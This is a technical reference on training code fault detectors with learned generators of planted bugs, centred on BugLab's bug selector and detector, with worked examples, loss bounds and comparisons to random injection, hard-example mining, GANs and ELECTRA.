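# Learned generators of hard training examples for detectors, and how well the detectors handle natural cases

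## Why detectors are trained on planted faults

A fault detector is a model that decides whether an input contains a fault and, in some tasks, where the fault is. The input may be program code, a chain of reasoning, a photograph or a file that could be malware. Developers often train detectors on planted faults because they have too few natural ones with reliable labels. In one family of methods, they also train a second model to produce faults that the detector misses. The Python function below contains an ordinary fault.

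```python
def can_board(passengers, seats):
    """Return True if the bus has a free seat for one more passenger."""
    return passengers <= seats
```

With 40 seats and 40 passengers, the function returns `True` even though no seat is free. The comparison should be `<`. Python runs the code without an error, and the only evidence of the mistake is the mismatch between the operator and the English sentence above it. Most code has no formal specification of what it should do, as Microsoft Research's *Finding and fixing bugs with deep learning* points out, so a detector has to use names and comments as well as program structure.

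If a programmer typed `<=` in haste, the fault is natural: it arose without anyone intending to produce a test or a training example. If a script took the correct function and swapped the operator, the fault is planted. The characters on the screen are the same either way. The practical difference lies in the label, the record that the function is faulty and that line 3 is to blame. A script writes the label in the same step as the fault, and the original line doubles as the repair. With a natural fault, somebody has to find it first. (The script's label does assume that the original was correct and that the swap changed what the function does. Both assumptions sometimes fail.)

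### Why natural faults are scarce

Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, conjecture that developers catch the vast majority of slips of this kind while testing locally, before they commit the change to the project's shared history. They did not measure this, but their own search found few such bugs, which fits the conjecture. They crawled the accessible repositories of all 285,000 packages in the Python Package Index, looked for a few kinds of small bug, filtered the candidates by hand and ended up with 2,374. About 400 of those (17.1%) were wrong comparison operators.

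That number is small partly because of the hand filtering. Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, instead searched the commit messages of 1,000 Java projects for words such as "bug", "fix" and "error", and collected 153,652 single-statement fixes. They checked 100 of the commits and found that the keyword rule had identified 94 correctly. *TSSB-3M* (2022) is larger still and contains roughly three million single-statement bugs mined from Python code. Natural bugs are therefore plentiful, but few have checked labels and are of the particular kind that a given detector is meant to find. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, had 872 natural wrong-operator bugs for training and 150,825 planted ones.

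Chip design has the same shortage as software. *BugGen 2.0* (2026) reports that reliable ground truth about bugs is still hard to get in quantity and that planting faults by hand does not scale.

Correct inputs, by contrast, are plentiful. Karampatsis and Sutton estimate one bug matching their simple templates per 1,600 to 2,500 lines of code. A paper by He and colleagues cites this work for a ratio of about one buggy program to 2,000 correct ones, but the original estimate counts lines. It divides all the bugs fixed over a project's history by the project's final size, so it also isn't the chance that a line is faulty today. The order of magnitude matters more than the exact ratio, and the imbalance can be far greater in other fields. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) note in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* that a detector that slides a window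 across a photograph may examine 100,000 patches of background for every object.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Imbalanced data can make a fairly accurate detector useless. He et al. trained a wrong-operator detector only on planted faults, then tested it on Python functions that included natural bugs from project histories. The following counts are calculated from the sizes of their test set and the percentages they report.

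| | Detector reports a fault | Detector reports no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 241 | 250 | 491 |
| Correct functions | 2,246 | 39,057 | 41,303 |
| Total | 2,487 | 39,307 | 41,794 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the detector reports (here 241 of 491, or 49%). Precision is the share of its reports that are real faults (241 of 2,487, or 9.7%). The false-positive rate is the share of correct inputs that it reports as faulty (2,246 of 41,303, or 5.4%). The base rate is the share of all inputs that are faulty (491 of 41,794, or 1.2%).

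Even with a false-positive rate of only 5.4%, a developer using this detector would read about nine false alarms for every real bug. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so adding more correct functions of the same sort does not change them. Precision depends on both rows, so it changes with the proportion of faulty functions. On a balanced test of 491 correct and 491 faulty functions, the same detector would raise about 27 false alarms, and its precision would be 90%. With one faulty function in a thousand, precision would fall below 1%. Any precision figure therefore needs to be reported with its base rate, and accuracy on a balanced test set gives a poor idea of what a user would see.

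Papers use the term "false positive rate" differently. Allamanis and colleagues report one of about 98% because only 19 of the 1,000 warnings they inspected were real bugs. In this report's terms, that is a precision of 1.9%, which does not determine the false-positive rate.

The base rate can change between training and use. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it meets. He et al. separated two parts of this shift in an experiment on variable misuse, where a programmer writes one variable in place of another. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with randomly planted faults, and it was close to perfect on a test set built the same way. When they replaced the planted faults in the test set with natural ones, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. They then added correct code in roughly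 realistic proportion, and precision dropped to 3%. Changing the faults mostly made the detector miss more bugs, while adding correct code made most of its warnings false alarms. Better planted faults might help with the missed bugs, but it is less obvious why they should help with the false alarms.

### Two models, one of which is kept

The simplest way to plant faults is random injection, which draws uniformly from a list of allowed changes. Many of these faults are easy to spot. The rest of this reference covers systems in which a second model, the generator, takes a correct input and makes a faulty version of it. The detector receives both faulty and untouched inputs, and has to report whether there is a fault and usually where. Training pushes the detector towards correct reports and the generator towards faults that the detector gets wrong. Once the detector has learned to catch swaps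 like the one in `can_board`, the generator gains little from them and shifts to other changes. After training, the developers discard the generator and keep the detector, as Allamanis and colleagues did with BugLab, their system for Python bugs.

Some generators are selectors, which only choose from a fixed list of changes, while others write the fault themselves. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), for example, trains a model to plant bugs by learning from real fixes in reverse. These bugs serve as exercises for fixers, models that repair faults already known to exist. Much of the recent work on generators is aimed at fixers. Because a fixer's task doesn't include determining whether a fault exists, researchers can improve it a great deal without learning much about false alarms.

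None of this makes the planted faults resemble natural ones. *RXSynth* (2026), which presents a collection of Java bugs modelled on real examples, notes that a planted defect can be genuine and still be a poor training example if the planted set as a whole differs too much from the real population.

### Earlier ideas

Programmers planted faults in code long before anyone trained a model on them. Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971, and he, Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward published it in 1978. The method evaluates a program's tests by making small changes to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and running the tests on each altered copy. If the tests still pass, either they are too weak or the change did not affect the program's behavior.

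Mutation testing came with an account of why planted faults might stand in for natural ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out two parts of it. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that test data able to expose the simplest changes to a program will also expose the larger set of wrong programs close to it. The paper proves versions of the coupling effect for restricted classes of program, including decision tables, and otherwise treats it as a question for experiment. Even where the effect holds, it applies to tests, which execute the code. A detector reads the code and generalises from examples, so the account does not guarantee that training on swapped operators will prepare it for a subtler mistake.

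Hard-example mining came from computer vision. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector, ran it on further images, added its false alarms to the training set and trained it again. Shrivastava and colleagues built this into every training step. Their method takes about 4,000 candidate regions from a pair of images, removes near-duplicates and updates the model on the 128 with the highest loss, the numerical measure of its error. With one of their networks, this raised the usual detection score by 2.4 points over a hand-tuned sampling rule. Like learned generators, mining concentrates training on what the model currently gets wrong. But it can only select from images that people have already collected and labelled, so it cannot relieve a shortage of faults. It was also first used to reduce false alarms, whereas a fault generator is meant to reduce misses.

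Generative adversarial networks are the best-known example of two models trained against each other. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to turn random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator to estimate the probability that a sample came from the real data. The generator is trained to maximise the discriminator's mistakes, and the goal is a good generator. In the ideal outcome, its samples match the data exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything, which would make it useless as a bug detector.

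The discriminator in a generative adversarial network learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones, so training the generator to fool it also makes the samples more realistic. A bug detector instead learns to distinguish faulty code from correct code. Training a generator to fool it favours faults that look like correct code, and these need not resemble the faults people make.

ELECTRA, a method for pre-training language models, looks the most similar. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) masked about 15% of the words in a text and had a small generator fill the gaps with plausible words. They trained a discriminator to tell whether each word was original or replaced, then discarded the generator. But they trained the generator only to predict the missing words, not to fool the discriminator. It made hard examples because plausible wrong words are hard to spot.

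Clark and colleagues also trained the generator adversarially, using reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through the choice of a discrete word, but this version did worse. The adversarial generator guessed the masked word correctly 58% of the time, against 65% for the ordinary one, and it put most of its probability on a single word, so its samples had little variety. Generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator worked best. These results suggest that the hardest examples are not necessarily the best ones. They don't settle the question for fault detection, though, because Clark and colleagues scored the discriminator on general language tasks after further training, rather than using it to find replaced words.

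### Three meanings of "natural"

The most obvious natural faults are mistakes people make, and researchers mostly know about these through fixes. This biases the sample, because a bug enters the data only if it got past the programmer's own checks and somebody later noticed and repaired it. The data therefore excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, which are arguably the ones a detector is most needed for.

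Models also make errors in ordinary use. A language model asked for a working function may return a broken one, and that fault is not planted. If the same model is asked to break a working function, the fault is planted, so knowing that a language model wrote a bug is not enough to tell which kind it is. The source of a bug can also affect results considerably. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) tests fixers on the same programming tasks with bugs from people, bugs from language models, and language-model bugs that people had edited. One change to the training method raised the repair rate by 11 percentage points on language-model bugs and by 3.4 points on bugs of human origin. Detection could behave differently from repair, but these figures are reason enough to keep the sources separate.

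Natural cases also include content found in the wild, such as machine-generated pictures in circulation, malware on a network or harmful requests sent to a chatbot. These count as natural here because nobody made them as test or training examples. "Fault" is an awkward word for them, since somebody often made them deliberately and may have meant them to escape notice. Their makers can adapt to a detector, whereas a programmer's typing errors do not, and the base rate may be both unknown and unstable.

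A detector trained against a generator usually gets better at finding the faults the generator plants, and often at finding randomly planted ones. The rest of this reference is about whether it also gets better at finding faults nobody planted, in each of these three senses, and whether it does so with a tolerable rate of false alarms.

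## Random, worst-case and learned choice of training faults

Any method that trains on planted faults has to settle which ones the detector practises on. Take a correct input $x$, such as a Python function, and the set $R(x)$ of changes that the developers allow. Write $L(x,r)$ for the detector's loss after change $r$, which is low if the detector confidently reports the right fault and high if it misses it. Training can then minimise one of three averages over the correct inputs:

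$$J_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{|R(x)|}\sum_{r \in R(x)} L(x,r)\Big]$$

$$J_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{r \in R(x)} L(x,r)\Big]$$

$$J_{\text{learned}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{r \in R(x)} S(r \mid x)\, L(x,r)\Big]$$

$J_{\text{random}}$ describes random injection. For each input, $J_{\text{worst}}$ counts only the change that the detector handles worst. $J_{\text{learned}}$ is an average over changes, where $S(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator makes change $r$ to input $x$. Training adjusts the detector to lower this average and the generator to raise it.

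Allamanis and colleagues started from the worst-case objective for BugLab and then replaced it with the learned one. The worst-case objective is much older than BugLab. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it to protect image classifiers from tampering in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and traced it back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues study how to choose practice environments for learning agents in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They connect random choice with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which holds that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there are no grounds for preferring one.

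### One function, four possible changes

The corrected version of `can_board` returns `passengers < seats`. Suppose the list allows only four changes to that expression. The losses below are invented. Each is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gives to the right answer, so 0.1 means a probability of about 90% and 2.3 means about 10%.

| Changed expression | Loss | Share under random injection | Share under a selector | Loss after the detector learns `<=` |
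|---|---|---|---|---|
| `passengers < passengers` | 0.1 | 25% | 5% | 0.1 |
| `passengers == seats` | 0.2 | 25% | 5% | 0.2 |
| `passengers > seats` | 0.4 | 25% | 20% | 0.4 |
| `passengers <= seats` | 2.3 | 25% | 70% | 0.1 |

Random injection gives a mean loss of 0.75, and the learned selector gives a mean of about 1.7 (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 2.3). The maximum loss is 2.3.

The detector has the most to learn from `<=` whichever objective it trains on. Even under random injection, that change supplies 77% of the loss, because the detector has nearly learned the other three. The selector raises the share to 94%. Here it mainly speeds up training, since the detector sees the `<=` fault 700 times in a thousand examples instead of 250. The gap between random injection and the selector widens as the list of possible changes grows. Functions in one of BugLab's test sets allowed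 130 changes on average. If 129 of them had a loss of 0.1 and one had a loss of 2.3, random injection would show the hard one less than once in a hundred examples, and that change would supply only about 15% of the loss.

If the detector learns to spot `<=` and its loss there drops to 0.1, the mean loss under random injection falls to 0.2 and the maximum falls to 0.4, which is the loss on `>`. The old selector's mean is only 0.165, lower than random injection's, because 70% of its examples still contain the fault that the detector has learned. A generator is therefore useful only if it adapts as the detector learns. If further training moves the 70% to `>`, with 20% on `==` and 5% on each of the others, the mean rises to 0.33.

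Concentrating on one fault can also cause forgetting, so a detector trained only on `>` may get worse at `<=` again. The worst-case objective corrects this automatically, because the loss on `<=` grows until it is the largest and `<=` is selected. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the same effect in hard-example mining, where a neglected class builds up loss until the method selects it. A learned selector makes the correction only after it has been trained on the new losses.

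### Why a generator replaces the maximum

With 130 possible changes, a computer could try them all, but each altered copy needs a fresh program analysis and a pass through the detector, and the scores go out of date as soon as the detector changes. Allowing two changes at once gives more than 8,000 pairs. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) studies sequences of edits that leave a program's behavior intact. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the paper proves that finding the worst one is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof concerns harmless edits rather than faults, but the search has the same structure. A generator that writes code freely has no fixed list of changes to search.

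Worst-case changes are easier to search for in images than in code, because a program can calculate how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, while a change such as replacing `<` with `<=` has no gradient to follow. Mądry and colleagues ran a gradient-based search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that one run reaches about as high a loss as any other gradient-based search would, though there could still be a few isolated points with much higher loss.

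A learned generator predicts which changes will be hard instead of searching for them. It takes the function as input once and outputs a probability for each change, based on what was hard in other functions. The mean loss under these probabilities cannot exceed the maximum loss, and equals it only if all the probability is on the hardest changes. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, conclude that a generator of image perturbations that perfectly maximised the loss would put all its probability on a single point. They therefore add a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. In their tests, more entropy improved robustness up to a point and then reduced it.

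### Other ways to find hard inputs

Gradient-based perturbation starts a new search for each input and carries nothing over from the last. The method that Mądry and colleagues use repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the image back within a set distance of the original. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) instead trains a network to produce the altered inputs, which is closer to a fault generator. A bigger difference is that a planted fault changes the correct label, so the detector has to learn to notice it, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the classifier should learn to ignore the change.

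Carefully chosen changes can expose weaknesses that random ones miss. Ramakrishnan and colleagues listed kinds of harmless edit and used gradients only to fill in the names and text. For one model that predicts function names, inserting a print statement lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 3.8 points when the printed text was random and by 10.2 points when it was chosen with gradients.

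Hard-example mining can't make new inputs. It also relies on losses, which, according to *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026), are a weak guide to difficulty early in training and take repeated passes over the data to keep current. Early losses are presumably also a weak guide for a generator that learns from the detector's loss.

Mining and generation overlap. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains game-playing agents with two kinds of adversary. One replays difficult levels from a store of those it has already sampled. The other also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the difficult results, so it creates new cases without a trained generator. The same method would work for faults if we planted five at random and trained on the one with the highest loss. In the four-change example, this picks the `<=` change 76% of the time, slightly more often than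 the selector does. With one hard change among 130, it finds that change less than 4% of the time. A learned generator is therefore useful only when the list of possible changes is long and what was hard in one function helps predict what will be hard in the next.

Fixed augmentation uses no feedback from the model. *RandAugment* (2019) picks each alteration with equal probability from 14 image operations. *UniformAugment* (LingChen, Khonsari and colleagues, 2020) shows that uniform sampling is enough if the operations leave the overall distribution of images roughly unchanged. That result doesn't cover fault injection, which is meant to turn correct inputs into faulty ones.

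### A bound from coverage

When should low loss on planted faults imply low loss on natural ones? One sufficient condition is that every natural fault appears in the allowed set. Let $N(r \mid x)$ be how often change $r$ occurs among natural faults in $x$. If the correct code behind the natural faults resembles the training code, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{r \in R(x)} N(r \mid x)\,L(x,r)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{r \in R(x)} L(x,r)\Big].$$

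The left side is an average over allowed changes, so it can't exceed the value for the worst change. Worst-case training is appealing because it doesn't require knowing how often each change occurs naturally.

The bound on the loss also limits the share of natural faults that the detector misses. A detector reports the right answer whenever it gives that answer more than half of the probability, so the loss on each missed fault is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The share missed is therefore at most the worst-case loss divided by 0.69. With a worst-case loss of 0.07, the detector misses at most about 10% of natural faults. With the 0.4 left over in the example, the limit is 58%, and above 0.69 there is no guarantee.

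The coverage condition usually fails for code. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, 2021) took 397 real bugs from five Java projects and searched for chains of small edits that would turn each repaired file back into the buggy one. The eleven standard edits of a popular mutation-testing tool fully recreated 14 of 471 file changes, and adding five more kinds of edit raised this to 27, or just under 6%. The main obstacles were bugs that needed a new method call or conditional block, which a fixed rule can't easily supply because there are so many possible calls and places to put them. Most of the bugs were fairly small, so the failures were due more to the list of edits than to the complexity of the bugs.

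Studies of mutation testing use a looser standard, the coupling effect, which requires only that tests that catch a planted bug also catch the real one. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found no coupled mutant for 459 of 1,502 bugs, or about 30%. In a sample of 50 of these bugs, 13 lacked a suitable kind of edit. Adding edits that change names would help, but it can easily quadruple the number of mutants. Extending the list of edits therefore makes the coverage condition more plausible, but it also makes the maximum harder to find.

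Some test sets exclude natural bugs that the training faults don't cover. For example, Allamanis and colleagues kept only natural bugs that their own list of changes could produce, so their results on that test set can't show how well the detector would handle other natural bugs.

Even with full coverage, the bound depends on the true maximum loss, but training only shows the loss on the examples the generator found. The gap between the two can be large. Dong and colleagues tested an image classifier trained against a one-step gradient search. It classified 79.9% of images correctly when the same kind of search altered them, but only 0.1% when a 20-step search altered them under the same limits. Training against a weak adversary can also protect against stronger ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models against one edit at a time, and the models also resisted longer sequences of edits.

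The worst-case loss may also stay high. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained was right only 46% of the time against their strongest adversary. For faults, the loss can also stay high because some changes look no different from what a programmer might have written. Allamanis and colleagues mention default settings, such as how many times to retry a network request, where a different number isn't a bug. If the best possible detector has a loss of 0.7 on such a change, the maximum loss can never fall below 0.7, and a perfect worst-case generator will eventually keep returning to a case from which the detector can learn nothing more.

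Dennis and colleagues met the same difficulty with mazes, where a worst-case adversary builds ones whose goal is unreachable. They instead reward the adversary for regret, which they estimate as the difference between the scores of two agents in the same maze. If neither agent can reach the goal, the difference is zero and the adversary gets no reward. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that this might help detectors improve despite spurious bugs, though they did not try it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall under regret when the adversary offers only cases where the agent can't reduce its regret any further, even though it could still improve on other cases.

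### A bound from frequencies

The other route compares how often each fault occurs naturally with how often the generator makes it. Write $N(r)$ and $G(r)$ for the two frequencies, with $r$ now standing for a particular fault in a particular input. If $G(r)$ is above zero wherever $N(r)$ is, then

$$\sum_r N(r)\,L(r) \;=\; \sum_r \frac{N(r)}{G(r)}\,G(r)\,L(r) \;\le\; \Big(\max_r \frac{N(r)}{G(r)}\Big)\sum_r G(r)\,L(r).$$

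A detector's average loss on natural cases is at most its average loss on generated cases times the largest ratio of any case's natural frequency to its generated frequency. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) prove a more general inequality, of which this is the extreme case.

The stale selector's mean loss was 0.165. If programmers make the four mistakes with frequencies of 10%, 10%, 60% and 20%, the largest ratio of natural frequency to selector frequency is 3, for `>` (60% against 20%). The mean loss on natural faults can then be at most 3 × 0.165 = 0.495. It is 0.29, well above the selector's figure. If the selector never produced `>`, the ratio would be infinite and the selector's loss would put no bound on the natural loss.

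This bound holds even if the generator doesn't find the maximum, but calculating it requires natural frequencies, which nobody knows in detail. Allamanis and colleagues provide a rough version by reporting how common each kind of bug is in their natural test set, among randomly planted bugs, and in their selector's output. Wrong comparison operators make up 17.1% of the natural bugs and 7.4% of the selector's, a ratio of 2.3, which is the highest for any kind. For random injection the highest ratio is 3.7, for wrong Boolean operators, so the selector does slightly better on this measure. The comparison is very coarse because each kind contains many individual faults. At least one of them must have a ratio as high as the kind as a whole, and the largest could be hundreds of times higher.

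There is reason to expect large ratios when a model writes the faults. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) argue in *BugPilot* that bugs introduced on purpose often fall outside the range of what people write, though they make bugs to train fixers rather than detectors. Mansour and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight by constructing a target distribution that puts extra weight exactly where the model errs. A natural distribution may not do this, but the generator's loss alone can't rule it out.

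Neither bound covers correct inputs. A yes-or-no detector that reported a fault in every file would have zero loss on faults, so it would satisfy both inequalities and still be useless. Developers can add "no change" to the allowed set, as Allamanis and colleagues do, and a small enough worst-case loss would then limit false alarms too. But the loss would have to be tiny, because correct functions heavily outnumber faulty ones. In practice, training with the learned selector can increase false alarms. When Allamanis and colleagues ran one type of detector on code in which developers had already repaired real bugs, it correctly found no fault in 47.5% of cases after training with random injection, but in only 32.9% after training with the learned selector.

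### The case for random injection

Random injection needs no second model, and developers can plant faults without running the detector. It also can't collapse. If a function allows $n$ changes, each has probability $1/n$, so the ratio of natural to planted frequency within that function never exceeds $n$, whatever mistakes programmers make. No other fixed choice of probabilities guarantees a lower limit. In the four-change example, the ratio is at most 4 under random injection but can reach 20 under the selector, which gives some changes a probability of only 5%. Making half of the examples at random would lower that limit to about 6.7. For a function with 130 possible changes, even the random bound is too loose to be much use, but it is finite, while a collapsed generator has no finite bound.

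*Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas, Suau and colleagues, 2021) compared random alterations of training images with the exact worst case, found by trying every allowed combination after each pass through the data. With one operation per image, random choice raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by 0.5 points, while the worst case lowered it by 1.1. The worst case was one of the same three operations more than half of the time, and it used the strongest settings 77% of the time. The setup differs from fault detection because the alterations don't change the right answer and the worst case was a single choice for the whole training set rather than one for each image.

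The same paper suggests why an earlier learned policy had beaten random choice. That policy's training was so noisy that it kept sampling the operations fairly evenly, and Blaas and colleagues conjecture that this, along with a mild progression from easy to hard, produced the gain. If they are right, the policy worked partly because it was bad at finding the maximum. Similarly, in mutation testing, *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) cites several studies in which selecting planted bugs at random was at least as effective as choosing particular kinds of edit.

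Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise between random and worst-case training, but it doesn't suit faults very well. They argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events, and they let the model ignore the worst few percent of random perturbations. Applied to the four changes with a tolerance of 30%, their objective would be 0.4 and would drop `<=` altogether. That is sensible if changes that are rare under random injection are also rare in use, but for faults this often isn't true. The `<=` change, for example, is probably the slip a programmer is most likely to make.

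Random injection is weakest when a hard case needs several parts to fit together. Dennis and colleagues note that randomly placed walls seldom form a maze, so an agent trained among them can fail in one. A fault that requires two coordinated edits would also be rare among random draws, even if the allowed set contained it.

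## How a bug selector and a bug detector are trained together

BugLab, which Allamanis and colleagues built for Python, trains a bug selector alongside a detector that tries to find and undo each planted edit. Because the detector also attempts repairs, it helps to keep its scores for finding bugs separate from its scores for repairing them.

### Rewrite rules and their inverses

BugLab makes every edit with a rewrite rule, which has a matching function that checks whether the rule applies at a given point in the program and a transformation function that makes the change. In `can_board`, the rule that turns `<` into `<=` matches only at the comparison. Each change $r$ is a pair $(\ell, \rho)$ of a location $\ell$ and a rule $\rho$.

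BugLab plants and repairs faults with the same rules, so each rule must have an inverse $\rho^{-1}$. For a rule that changes `<` to `<=`, the inverse changes `<=` back to `<`. When BugLab plants a fault, it records $(\ell, \rho^{-1})$ as the answer the detector should give.

The rules cover four kinds of bug. The last column below counts the rewrites that Allamanis and colleagues list for a seven-line sample function.

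| Kind of bug | What the rules can change | Example | Rewrites in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | A variable, into another one already defined | `seats` becomes `passengers` | 27 |
| Argument swapping | The order of two arguments in a call | `bar(b, c)` becomes `bar(c, b)` | 1 |
| Wrong operator | An operator, into a compatible one | `<` becomes `<=` | 26 |
| Wrong literal | `True` and `False`, or a whole number from -2 to 2 | `0` becomes `1` | 9 |

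That makes 63 rewrites at 22 locations. By the same rules, the single line in `can_board` allows seven rewrites. Five change the comparison operator, and two swap a variable, one on each side of the comparison.

Some restrictions keep the faults from being too obvious. An operator can change only to another of the same type, so `<` can become `>` but not `+`. A variable can replace another only if the program has already defined it. In the sample function, `c_is_neg` can be a replacement only after the line that assigns it. Without this rule, many planted faults would be references to undefined variables, which ordinary programming tools already catch.

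BugLab also has rewrites meant to preserve the program's behavior. They rename variables, delete comments, turn `a < b` into `b > a`, or swap the two branches of an `if` statement and negate its condition. One version of the system applies them before the code reaches the selector, to give both models more varied examples. The selector measurements below come from this version.

### One design for both models

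The selector reads correct code and chooses a rewrite that breaks it. The detector reads code that may be broken and chooses a rewrite that restores it. Both models therefore take in a function and put out a probability for each possible rewrite, and Allamanis and colleagues use the same network design for both. Each model splits the choice into two parts:

$$p(\ell, \rho \mid x) = p_{\text{loc}}(\ell \mid x)\; p_{\text{rew}}(\rho \mid \ell, x)$$

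The selector and the detector each give a probability to every location in the function, then to every rewrite possible there. The locations include an extra entry called NoBug. If the selector chooses NoBug, it leaves the function unchanged, and if the detector chooses it, it reports that the function is correct.

Suppose the detector is given `passengers <= seats`. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the fault being in the operator and, given that location, a probability of 0.6 to `<` being the repair. The correct answer, changing `<=` to `<`, then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With the logarithmic loss from the earlier example, the loss is 1.20, of which 0.69 comes from the location and 0.51 from the repair. Because the two parts are added, a fault can score as hard when the detector assigns a low probability to either its location or its repair.

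Both models represent a function as a graph. Its nodes include the tokens (roughly the words and symbols of the code), larger pieces of syntax, and variables. Its edges record relationships such as which earlier line may have last written to a variable. Functions in BugLab's random test set average 260 nodes and 601 edges. Allamanis and colleagues tried two kinds of network on these graphs. A graph neural network gives each node a vector, or list of numbers, and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the node's neighbours. A relational transformer called GREAT processes the tokens as a sequence and also uses the links between them.

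Either network produces a vector for each location, and a second, small network turns these vectors into location scores. To score a replacement, the model compares the location's vector with a vector for the candidate variable, operator or literal. A separate network scores argument swaps, using the two arguments and the parameters of the function being called.

The selector and detector have the same design but separate parameters, and they train towards opposite goals. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* instead trains a single set of parameters to both write and fix bugs.

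### The training loop

Allamanis and colleagues give a simplified version of their procedure in which the two models take turns:

1. Take a correct function and draw $k = 5$ rewrites according to the selector's probabilities.
2. Apply each rewrite to its own copy of the function and label the copy with the inverse rewrite. Add the untouched function, labelled NoBug.
3. Train the detector on these examples.
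4. Measure the updated detector's loss on each rewrite, and note which one has the highest loss.
5. Train the selector to choose that rewrite when it sees the original function.
6. Start again with the updated selector.

In step 4, BugLab searches only the five rewrites that it has already made for the detector, although in principle it should search all the allowed ones. It is more likely to find the hardest rewrite if the selector is already good. Five independent draws include that rewrite 41% of the time if the selector gives it a probability of 10%, but only 5% of the time if the probability is 1%.

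A selector that has wrongly ruled out a rewrite would never test it again, so BugLab adds randomness through an epsilon-greedy policy, with epsilon set at 0.02. Normally this means that 2% of draws are made uniformly at random, regardless of the selector's preferences. In a function with 130 possible rewrites, a neglected one would then have about one chance in 1,300 of being among the five drawn. The selector must therefore discover most hard rewrites by generalising from other functions, rather than by drawing them by chance in the same one. In the slides for *Bug Detection and Repair with ML*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt also give the selector a temperature, which controls how strongly the draws favour its most probable choices.

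### Learning from a discrete choice

Step 5 trains the selector by imitation because gradients can't pass from the detector to the selector. The selector chooses discrete edits, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and BugLab has to rewrite the code and analyse it again before passing it to the detector. Microsoft Research lists the lack of a gradient among the differences between BugLab and generative adversarial networks.

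Two other methods address the problem. Clark and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on ELECTRA's generator, adjusting the probability of each sampled word according to how far the discriminator's loss exceeds an expected value. *Learning to Sample Replacements for ELECTRA Pre-Training* (2021) gives the generator a second output that learns to estimate the discriminator's loss for every word in the vocabulary.

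BugLab turns the problem into ordinary classification, with the hardest of the five rewrites as the correct answer. If $K$ is the set of sampled rewrites and $r^*$ is the one with the highest detector loss, the selector's own loss amounts to

$$L_S = -\ln \frac{S(r^* \mid x)}{\sum_{r \in K} S(r \mid x)}.$$

For example, suppose the selector gave `<=` a probability of 10% and the other four sampled rewrites a total of 70%. Then `<=` has one eighth of the probability assigned to the five, so the selector's loss is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. Training raises the score of `<=` and lowers the scores of the other four. The sum leaves out the rewrites that BugLab did not sample. Otherwise, training would lower their scores too, even though nobody had measured how hard they were.

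This method is simple, but it ignores how large the losses are. A rewrite with a loss of 2.3 becomes the target whether the next highest loss is 2.2 or 0.1. If the detector handles all five rewrites easily, the hardest of them still becomes the target, and that function counts as much in the selector's training as one with a difficult fault. The reinforcement-learning update uses the size of the loss, but it is noisier.

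### Two pools of examples

In practice, BugLab runs all the steps at the same time instead of taking turns. The steps run in separate processes that share two pools of examples, one for training the detector and one for training the selector. Other processes regularly copy the current models and use them to make new examples for the pools. BugLab removes an example after using it four times. This keeps each model training against a fairly recent version of the other.

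Making the examples takes a lot of computing. The detector trains on 300 rounds of 200,000 examples, or 60 million in all. Each example is used at most four times, so BugLab has to make at least 15 million different ones. It installs each package and its dependencies to work out details such as variable types, and analyses each function again after every rewrite. The instructions for Microsoft's code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *neurips21-self-supervised-bug-detection-and-repair* page, say that this usually takes around 400 worker processes. They also warn that outsiders can't replicate the joint training without substantial work, because Microsoft could not share all of its infrastructure.

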